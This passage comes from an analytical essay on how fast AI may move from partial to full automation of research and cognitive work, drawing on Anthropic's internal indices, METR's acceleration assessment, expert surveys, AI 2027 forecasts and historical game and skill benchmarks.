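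The 26% is also sensitive to the ratings. Anthropic itself mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Suppose that the models wrongly rated one in ten pieces of AL3 work as AL4. With 90% of the work at AL3 or above, the true AL4 share, s, would satisfy:

s + 0.1 × (90% − s) = 26%

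This gives about 19%, which is just below the milestone.

New work can also raise the share that AI leads. Suppose people in a laboratory do 100 pieces of research a month. Claude makes experiments easier to run, so the laboratory adds 35 that it would not have run before, all led by Claude. Claude now leads 35 of 135 pieces, or 26%, although people still do everything they did before. Davidson's fixed 2020 weights avoid this problem, but an index based on current work records has no fixed list of tasks.

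Kwa's model needs the share of human effort that AI has replaced, and the index doesn't give that directly. A forecaster would have to guess how much time each level saves. If AL4 saves three quarters of the time on a task and AL3 saves a quarter, then the August figures imply:

0.26 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.25 ≈ 36% of the work

If AL3 saves half the time instead, the answer is about 52%. Most of the work was at AL3 in August, so the guess about how much time AL3 saves matters more than the widely reported 26%.

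### Shares of code

Anthropic began publishing the share of its code that Claude writes before it began publishing the index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and tools in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, which Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

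These figures cover only writing code, which is one part of AI research. Using them as the automated share of all AI research would make the interval seem almost over. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the limit at Anthropic is now human review of the code that Claude generates.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week: 16 writing code, 8 reviewing it and 16 on everything else. Claude takes over 90% of the writing, which leaves 1.6 hours, but checking Claude's code adds 6 hours of review. The same work now takes 31.6 hours, so the uplift is 40 ÷ 31.6, or about 1.3. Automating 90% of the code writing therefore gives the same uplift as automating 21% of the whole job.

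The amount of code has risen far more than any plausible measure of progress. Rai reports that in the three months to September 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The value of Claude's internal use, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Neither figure measures how much of the extra output was useful. Economists at Anthropic and outside researchers found that engineers were making about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but warned that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*.

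The same study found that agents, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own, passed the company's employees in total working hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees were directing worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

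Hiring is a harder test of automation, because a company that could replace its staff would presumably need fewer of them. Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Junior employees have fallen from 21% to 14% of its technical staff since early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, but technical hiring as a whole grew. About a third of its machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. These figures are consistent with AI taking over some junior work, but not with it being able to replace whole teams.

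Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, the part that goes to things like computing power instead of people. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers. Anthropic's filing comes close to such a measure. The company's internal Claude use, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs in April 2026. However, this comparison makes the capital share look larger than it is, because the staff costs exclude payment in shares and Anthropic's cost of running Claude is probably below what it charges customers.

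### What staff say about their own uplift

Kwa converts uplift into a share of work with the formula share = 1 − 1 ÷ uplift. The table applies this formula to several estimates for Anthropic's staff.

| Estimate | Uplift | Implied share of work automated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier staff survey | 1.5 | 33% |
| Outside estimate by Redwood Research | 1.55 | 35% |
| Staff claim for Claude Mythos | 4 | 75% |
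| Staff polls on Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 | 83% |
| Staff polls on the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | 92% |

Anthropic reported that employees in the earlier survey said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. The 60% is almost twice the share of work that their productivity estimate implies they handed over, because people can use AI on a task without handing it over.

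Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, disputes the claim of a fourfold gain in detail in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It roughly guesses that AI helped as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. It argues that a real fourfold gain would mean full automation of AI research was much closer, and adds that informed employees who had thought about the question seemed to put the figure nearer 1.5.

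The polls from October 2026 gave even higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an average of about 12, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR, which studied the polls, considered them very weak evidence because employees answered casually and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted from its own research that people struggle to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them.

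Errors in uplift change the implied share much less near the top of the table than near the bottom. Cutting the October figure from 12 to 6 lowers the implied share from 92% to 83%, while cutting an uplift of 1.5 to 1.2 halves the share from 33% to 17%. A forecaster who uses uplift to locate the early milestone is therefore using the conversion where it is most sensitive to error.

### Whether research has become faster

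If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress should speed up. METR looked for such a speedup inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using unpublished benchmark scores, records of training computation and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

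The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

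This newer finding is stronger than what Anthropic had published. Anthropic's documentation for two recent models gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. Even people with access to a laboratory's data therefore disagree about whether it has passed a milestone it defined itself.

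There are several reasons to doubt the factor of two:

- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may rise faster than AI's usefulness for research does.
- Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.
- METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, according to the AI news blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
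- The same blog gives a speed-up of only 1.4 when METR includes the models of every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

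Even a reliable estimate of the speed-up would not determine the share of research that AI has automated. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.8. Davidson's smallest gain from automating a share x of the work is 1/(1 − x), which equals 1.8 when x is 44%. His largest gain is the cube of that, which equals 1.8 when x is 18%. Anthropic's 26% falls between the two.

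Kwa's formula, by contrast, raises 1/(1 − f) to a power of at most 0.35, so AI would have to automate at least 81% of the research to speed up software progress by a factor of 1.8. The comparison is rough because the benchmark index also reflects growth in computation. But if METR is right about the speed-up and the automated share is close to 26%, extra labour must speed up progress more than Kwa assumed, and the rest of the interval would be shorter than his model predicts.

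### AI in other kinds of work

Data from outside the laboratories cover far more people but measure the share of tasks automated less directly. Anthropic's usage data separate conversations in which a person hands Claude a task, which Anthropic calls automation, from those in which the two work on it together. In November 2025, 45% of conversations were automation and 52% were collaborative. The automated share had fallen by four percentage points since the previous report even though the models had improved, partly because new product features changed how people worked with Claude. These percentages cover only the work people bring to Claude, so a bookkeeper who automates one task a week with Claude and does the rest by hand counts as 100% automated.

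Usage is also concentrated in a few tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations and 32% of the traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude. A few tasks could therefore account for most of the growth in use while AI's reach across the economy hardly changed.

Anthropic's Economic Index report uses a related measure to estimate how much of an occupation Claude can do. It weights each task Claude covers by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. Suppose a clerk's job consists of data entry (50% of its importance), answering queries (30%) and meeting clients (20%). If Claude succeeds at 90% of data entry and 70% of queries but never meets clients, it can do 0.45 + 0.21, or 66%, of the job. Data entry keyers and database architects are among the high-scoring occupations.

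This comes closer to Davidson's measure than the others, because someone could combine the occupations into one percentage by weighting them by earnings. That percentage would still be too high. At a success rate of 70%, somebody has to find the three queries in ten that went wrong, and a firm that must check every answer may save nothing. In that case, AI can't "readily" perform the task in Davidson's sense. Claude's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, so an average over many short tasks would overstate how well it handles whole projects.

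Software development offers one measure that covers many companies. In mid-2026, The Next Web put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, or about 2.6 million changes a week. This is far below the 90% within Anthropic, though it excludes other companies' tools and private code, where most commercial software is.

Scores on benchmarks of professional work may only show how AI models compare with each other. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, uses a version of GDPval, a set of tasks from professional occupations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts 220 tasks and produces files, and a panel of judges compares two models' results at a time. Artificial Analysis converts the comparisons into Elo scores, with one model fixed at 1,600. A model with 1,700 points would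 win about 64% of its comparisons with that reference model. It might win with slightly better reports that clients would still reject, so a rising score can't show when AI became able to do 20% of professional tasks.

### What Davidson's yardstick gives

Davidson has a simpler way to check the early milestone, which is to compare the money AI could add to the economy with the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers earn:

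automated share ≈ value that AI could add in a year ÷ $50 trillion

Automating 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year, and automating 20% about $10 trillion. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which corresponds to 0.02% to 0.2% of tasks. He concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. With its default settings, his simulation did not reach 1% until about 2029.

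AI companies now earn much more. If the leading developers together take in roughly $150 billion a year, that gives 0.3%, which is still below 1%. That revenue would be about a seventieth of $10 trillion.

Revenue is a poor measure of what AI could do, however, and the corrections are large. Customers buy AI because it is worth more to them than it costs. If each dollar of revenue brings $3 of value, the share is 0.9%. Many firms that would profit from AI don't use it yet, or use it for only part of the work it could do. If actual use is a tenth of profitable use, the share is 9%:

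$150 billion × 3 ÷ 0.1 = $4.5 trillion, or 9% of $50 trillion

These multipliers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of either, so the same revenue is compatible with both 0.3% and 9%. To reach 20%, the two multipliers together would have to raise the 0.3% by a factor of 67, for example with $5 of value per dollar and actual use at 7.5% of its potential.

Falling prices also make revenue a less accurate measure of automation. If AI translates a document for $1 when a translator would have charged $100, revenue rises by $1, but the task keeps its 2020 weight of $100 in Davidson's measure. Revenue can then understate automation a hundredfold in the fields where AI has automated the most. It can also overstate automation, because some customers pay for things that nobody did before, such as thousands of extra drafts of an advertisement. Davidson adds that his $10 trillion figure for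 the 20% milestone is a little too high, since many tasks include some physical labour. If only 70% of workers' income paid for cognitive work, the figure would be $7 trillion.

Revenue growth is no better a guide to the date of the milestone. Going from $150 billion to $10 trillion takes about six doublings. If the market doubled every two years, as the estimates Davidson found in 2023 suggested, that would take 12 years. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, six doublings take 20 months. Anthropic started from a small base and presumably won some customers from competitors, so the whole market can't have grown as fast.

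### Why a laboratory can be at 26% and the economy below 1%

The yardstick and Anthropic's index can both be right, because AI research is a tiny part of all work. Suppose the people who develop AI earn $50 billion a year worldwide, or 0.1% of all earnings. If AI could do 26% of their work, it would have automated 0.026% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and even doing all of their work would bring that only to 0.1%.

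AI research is also one of the easiest kinds of work to automate, for the reasons Davidson gave, and Anthropic goes further in using AI than ordinary firms would. Its staff use unreleased models, and its engineers can change their routines without asking a regulator. Few other employers would spend more on AI than on payroll. A task that AI can do only at that price doesn't meet the condition that firms would profit from automating it.

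The yardstick for the economy is based on what customers pay for, which reflects delays in adoption, whereas the laboratory index includes work that AI does under human supervision. A fair comparison would raise the economy's figure to allow for slow adoption and lower the laboratory's to allow for supervision.

Some of the laboratory's progress should still carry over to the wider economy. If software developers receive 3% of the world's earnings and AI could readily do half of their tasks, that alone would put the economy at 1.5%, five times what the revenue calculation gives. The economy may therefore already be above 1%, even if it is far from 20%.

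A forecaster who uses Davidson's three-year interval needs a date for the automation of 20% of tasks across the whole economy, which the index can't provide. Adding three years to August 2026 because Anthropic had just passed 20% would repeat the mistake of applying the economy's interval to a milestone for AI research. It would also treat one company's supervised work as the whole field's automated work.

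### From 1% to 26%

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like the start of a short interval, but part of the speed may come from how the scale works. For a task to reach AL4, AI must do "most" of it. Suppose that Claude could do 45% of the steps in a typical research task in February and 55% in August. If many tasks were close to this average, many would move from AL3 to AL4 in those six months, although Claude had improved by only ten points on each. Growth in the AL4 share could later slow just as abruptly, once the typical tasks had reached AL4 and only the unusual ones remained.

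Extending the series shows how little two percentages determine. The table counts 1% for February, the highest value it could have had.

| Assumption after August 2026 | When AL4 covers (almost) all AI research at Anthropic | Share in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The share keeps growing by the same factor | November 2026 | 100% |
| The share rises along an S-curve, as in Kwa's model | About June 2027, for 99% | 92% |
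| The share keeps rising by the same number of points | February 2028 | 51% |

If the February share was really 0.3%, the S-curve reaches 99% in about March 2027 instead of June. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this forecast as consistent with other methods. Todd's dates fall between those of the S-curve and the straight line, but no data support the step from leading research to nearly automating it, since the share at AL5 was still zero in August.

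All three rows stop at AL4, where a person still supervises. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

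OpenAI describes its progress by the kind of worker AI could replace. In September 2026 it claimed to have an automated research intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The interval between these milestones would be 18 months, compared with a median of more than four years for AI research in Davidson's simulations. But the 2028 date is a company target, and the intern milestone doesn't correspond to a particular percentage of research being automated.

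Performance on a single test can go from partial to nearly complete quickly. On CORE-Bench, where AI has to rerun the code behind published papers and reproduce their results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to nearly always succeeding 15 months later, according to Anthropic. But every CORE-Bench task has the same form and supplies the code and data. Research also includes work without a set form or supplied materials, such as deciding which results are worth having, and Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up the company's own development.

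Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, so some of these extrapolations will soon be easy to check. A figure of about 50% for February 2027 would fit the straight line, and one above 90% would fit the S-curve. Measuring the rest of the interval would also require Anthropic to publish how much work has reached AL5 and outside evaluators to check the ratings.

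## Expert judgements of the interval

Measurements so far cover only the start of the interval, and forecasters estimate the rest by judgement. A few state an interval directly, but more often a group dates two milestones separately, and readers have to subtract one date from the other to get the interval.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks about complete automation in two ways. It asks some participants about high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about full automation of labour, which means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

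In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors combined the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of doing every occupation by 2116.

Under the survey's definitions, the 69 years between these dates can't be an interval in which easy tasks are automated first and whole jobs much later. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as taking blood, reading charts and calming patients, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the nurse's job too. If anything, all occupations should become automatable before all tasks do, because people also do many tasks unpaid.

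The researchers who ran the survey couldn't explain the difference between the answers to the two questions. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes their conclusion that, insofar as the questions describe the same event, the difference seems to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. Someone asked about every occupation may think of the one that seems hardest to automate, while someone asked about tasks may think of a typical one. thezvi suggests that some respondents expected people to bar machines from at least one job. That would produce a very late date, but the definition concerns what people could build, not what they would allow. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. If careful readers can misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

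The size of the effect also depends on the probability. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, a gap of only ten years. So a forecaster can't correct for the wording by subtracting a fixed number of years.

Even for a single milestone, the date depends on how AI Impacts asks the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, participants give the year by which the milestone has, say, a 50% chance of being reached. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will be reached by a specified year. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can move the date for one milestone by 10 to 15 years. A forecaster who took an early milestone from one version and full automation from the other could therefore create or erase an interval several times as long as Davidson's three years through framing alone.

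In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski treats both questions as attempts to date the same event and merges the answers into a single median of 2073. This removes the 69-year gap, which seems right to the extent that the gap came from the wording. He also finds that people have reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date.

The next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, shows the same pattern. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%.

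| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the interval has almost halved in two years and that the survey team still doesn't know why it is so large. The team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. The team thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the team sampled from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

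The surveys come closer to giving an interval when they ask about narrower achievements. In 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. That is at least 19 years before 2047, their date for AI being able to do every task. The gap is far longer than Davidson's median, but it starts and ends at different points from his. AI may be able to build one website well before it can do 20% of cognitive work, and "every task" includes physical work such as laying bricks, which he leaves out.

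Portfolio also cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That is close to 20%, but it counts hours in which people use AI. A forecaster who added three years to 2030 to estimate the date of full automation would be confusing the use of AI with its ability to replace the worker.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions whose forecast dates people often compare. The "weakly general AI" question asks when a single system will pass four tests. The system must convince judges in a Turing test, answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI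 system" question requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, high scores on a broad set of exams and on programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

The median dates for the two were about five years apart in August 2025 and about five and a half years apart in November. On 26 July 2026 the medians were August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032, from about 1,900, just over four years apart. The difference between two medians isn't a median interval, because the medians come from separate sets of forecasts and the median forecaster in one set may not be the median forecaster in the other.

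The interval of four or five years is close to Davidson's estimate, but the similarity is not reliable evidence of agreement, given what the questions require.

Passing the first four tests is weak evidence of what share of paid work AI can do. The question also can't resolve until somebody organises the Turing test. The later milestone includes a robot, so progress in robotics could determine when it is reached, even if AI had mastered office work long before.

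### Benchmarks and gaps

Forecasters can also split the interval into pieces and judge each one. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others did this in April 2025 in the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. Their end point was the superhuman coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI that, on its own, gets as much done as an AI company's coders would if they were all as good as the best one, each worked 30 times as fast and there were 30 copies of each.

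Their "benchmarks and gaps" method started from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering in which an AI agent works on a well-defined machine-learning problem and gets an automatic score. The forecasters first estimated when AI would match strong human engineers on it, then listed what would still separate such an AI from a superhuman coder:

- time horizon, or handling projects that take people weeks instead of hours
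- engineering complexity, or working in very large and tangled codebases
- feedback loops, or making progress where no automatic score exists
- parallel projects, or managing several pieces of work that affect each other
- specialisation in the private tools and techniques of a leading laboratory
- cost and speed
- any other difficulty that the list had missed

The experts estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the existing pace of progress, added the estimates, and then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research in the meantime. If the gaps total 40 months and AI makes research 1.6 times as fast on average, the interval is 25 months. Adding the estimates is correct only if each one covers just the extra time needed after AI has closed the earlier gaps. If AI learns to handle large codebases while it is learning to handle long projects, counting both in full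 makes the interval too long.

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Much of it concerned the time horizon, which the forecasters allowed to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The horizon then takes about 31 months to grow from 15 minutes to a working month, and about 40 months if it starts at 15 seconds, which is 60 times shorter. With constant five-month doublings, the lower starting point would add about 30 months instead of nine. titotal argued that much of what readers credited to data came from the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. titotal also objected that the formula for AI's help with research gave implausible results when run backwards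 over previous years.

In his published reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, including problems with the speed-up formula, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite. The AI Futures Project repeated this defence that December. The argument supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but it does not give the date of the bend, which a forecast of the interval needs.

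The AI Futures Model replaced the method in December 2025. It sets the end point by a single threshold instead of a list of gaps, but choosing that threshold still takes judgement. Kokotajlo was unsure whether full automation of coding would require a time horizon of one month or one of 100 years, at an 80% success rate. The two are about ten doublings apart. At four months per doubling, that uncertainty amounts to about three and a half years, which is longer than Davidson's whole interval.

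*AI 2027* also relied on judgement for the gaps between later milestones. The forecasters estimated how long the existing human staff would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed them up. If people alone would need four years and AI makes research seven times as fast, the step takes about seven months. The forecasters worked backwards from their guess for the first step to estimate how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so that guess affected the speed of everything that followed.

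### What the AI Futures authors expect

Lifland and Kokotajlo publish personal forecasts beside their model's results, which shows how far they trust it. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence as follows:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
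| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years | 57% | 40% |

The model's median is longer than three years, and his own is a little over two. He moved probability mostly to intervals of one to three years. He expected a faster transition because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips and automates the wider economy, though this takes longer to matter than software research. He also argued that a laboratory with almost unlimited AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. He thought unknown mistakes in the model pointed towards a slower transition, but gave them less weight.

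This interval starts when coding is fully automated and ends when AI is far beyond human experts, both later than the corresponding points in Davidson's interval. The two intervals only partly overlap, so similar lengths don't confirm each other.

Kokotajlo also moved probability towards faster transitions. He trusted the model less on the speed of the transition than on the date of the Automated Coder, and thought that little evidence about the speed would arrive within a year. In the model, early dates go with short intervals. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have AI's self-improvement accelerating faster than *AI 2027* assumed, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo suggested that late dates might go with short intervals instead, because a late Automated Coder would have far more computing power to use.

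The 2026 updates moved the dates a lot but barely changed the interval. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's new median for it was around July 2029, only about a year after his median for the Automated Coder.

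In a later update, Brendan Halstead allowed for the missing chip production by randomly assigning each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no limit. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, in case research has delays that no model includes. He had called a transition of more than five years quite unlikely once chip production counts, but these limits only halve its probability, because half the simulations can still run longer than that. The authors also decided that all their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down has to add time for that.

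### Laboratory targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a schedule with 18 months between the company's research intern and its automated researcher. OpenAI says it reached the intern milestone on time, by its own measurements.

The second date, March 2028, roughly fits current trends. The intern's tasks take a skilled researcher a few days. Going from three working days to three working months multiplies the length by about 20, or 4.4 doublings, so 18 months allows about four months per doubling. That is close to the recent doubling time that Kokotajlo cites for METR's time horizon. He expected the trend to slow as companies run out of room to scale up reinforcement learning. If each doubling took seven months, about the average before 2024, the same increase would take two and a half years, until spring 2029.

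*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI's target. This agreement is weak evidence if both dates come from the same trend. The paper also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, which is the length of task the intern is supposed to handle.

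The length of the interval also doesn't fully describe the step from partial to full automation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to handing AI all the execution of AI research, such as writing code and filtering training data. By November 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. An automated researcher would also have to choose what to work on, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities. An 18-month interval would therefore require AI to learn to choose research about as quickly as it has learned to carry it out.

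### Incentives and track records

Announcing a near date helps a company attract investors and recruits, and missing the date by a year does it little harm. This is a reason to discount the 18 months, though some company researchers make the same forecasts in private, where they have less to gain. AI Futures gives such views some weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected full coding automation by 2029, that would be good evidence against it.

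The survey respondents have no such stake, but the AI Futures Project doubts that most of them have thought much about the question. Their forecasts have also moved earlier. The median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, so the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Judged by the later survey, the earlier forecast was too slow, which makes the long intervals in the surveys harder to trust.

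The AI Futures authors have published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid change, and may find it hard to abandon. They have nevertheless moved their dates later by years and then earlier again, and they grade their old predictions in public. In mid-2026 they estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. That is a respectable record for the period before full automation of coding, but it doesn't test their forecasts for the period after it. Kokotajlo also said in December 2025 that private information, which outsiders can't check, was pushing him towards earlier dates.

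None of these groups has a track record of forecasting intervals. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and an interval takes longer to resolve than a single date because both milestones have to be reached. OpenAI's interval will be among the first to come due, in March 2028, but the company defines both milestones and has so far judged its own progress towards them.

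## How long past automation took to go from partial to complete

The interval between partial and full automation by AI can only be forecast so far, but some older cases of automation are complete and have start and end dates. Machines have gone from beginner to champion at several games, and machinery has taken over trades that once employed hundreds of thousands of people. None of these cases exactly matches the step from partial to full automation of cognitive work.

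### Single skills

AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys of AI researchers, has dated when machines entered and left the range of human performance in several skills. Usually a machine enters the range when it performs as well as a beginner and leaves it when it matches or beats the best people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the range from an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to 2,882, the highest any person has reached.

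| Skill | Machines enter the range | Machines leave the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program plays at beginner level | 2006, a program's rating passes the best person's | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956, a program easily beats novices | 1994, a program draws six games with the world champion | 38 |
| Go | Before 1987, programs play better than beginners | 2017, AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
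| StarCraft | 1998, programs can beat a new player | 2018, AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012, a program beats untrained people | 2015, a program beats a trained person | 3 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, a program comes close to specialists | 2016, a program matches specialists | 20 |

The studies use different standards for when an AI has passed the human range. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts ends the chess range in 2006 because one match doesn't establish a higher rating. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, accepts a match win, partly because a newer AlphaGo beat the winning version in 89 of 100 games a few months later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) accepts six draws, although the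 program never beat the champion, who withdrew with cancer after those games. Korzekwa (2020) ends the StarCraft range at a match against one strong professional, so a full crossing may have taken longer.

The short time machines took to cross the human range in labeling photographs depends on where that range starts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at 81% of images labeled correctly within five guesses, the median for five people. Machines took more than 14 years to reach that level.

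In automated detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, a small remaining weakness lasted for years. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says the last step took about ten years, but the dates she gives are 20 years apart. A 1996 program caught 88% of cases, more than the average specialist's 82%, but it wrongly flagged about 17% of healthy patients, compared with 5% for specialists. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% of cases and wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy patients.

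The chess interval is shorter if, as Davidson argues, only the skill range among paid players matters. That range starts at a rating of roughly 2,200. If programs improved steadily between 1957 and 2006, they gained about 43 points a year and crossed the professional range in about 15 years instead of 49. Fifteen years is still five times Davidson's median interval.

His interval also includes the differences between skills, which the time to cross one skill leaves out. Suppose the four games in the table each made up a quarter of the work in a small economy. Machines automated 25% of that work in 1994, 50% in 2006, 75% in 2017 and all of it by 2018, so going from 25% to 100% took 24 years. But researchers chose which games to work on and when, so these dates partly reflect their interests.

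AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the index to these records, has not changed since 2022. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's newer *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives much shorter times. It places groups of people on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only technical and scientific tests. On that scale, AI passed the average person in December 2022 and the domain expert in May 2025, and on current trends would reach top performers in October 2027, less than five years after passing the average person.

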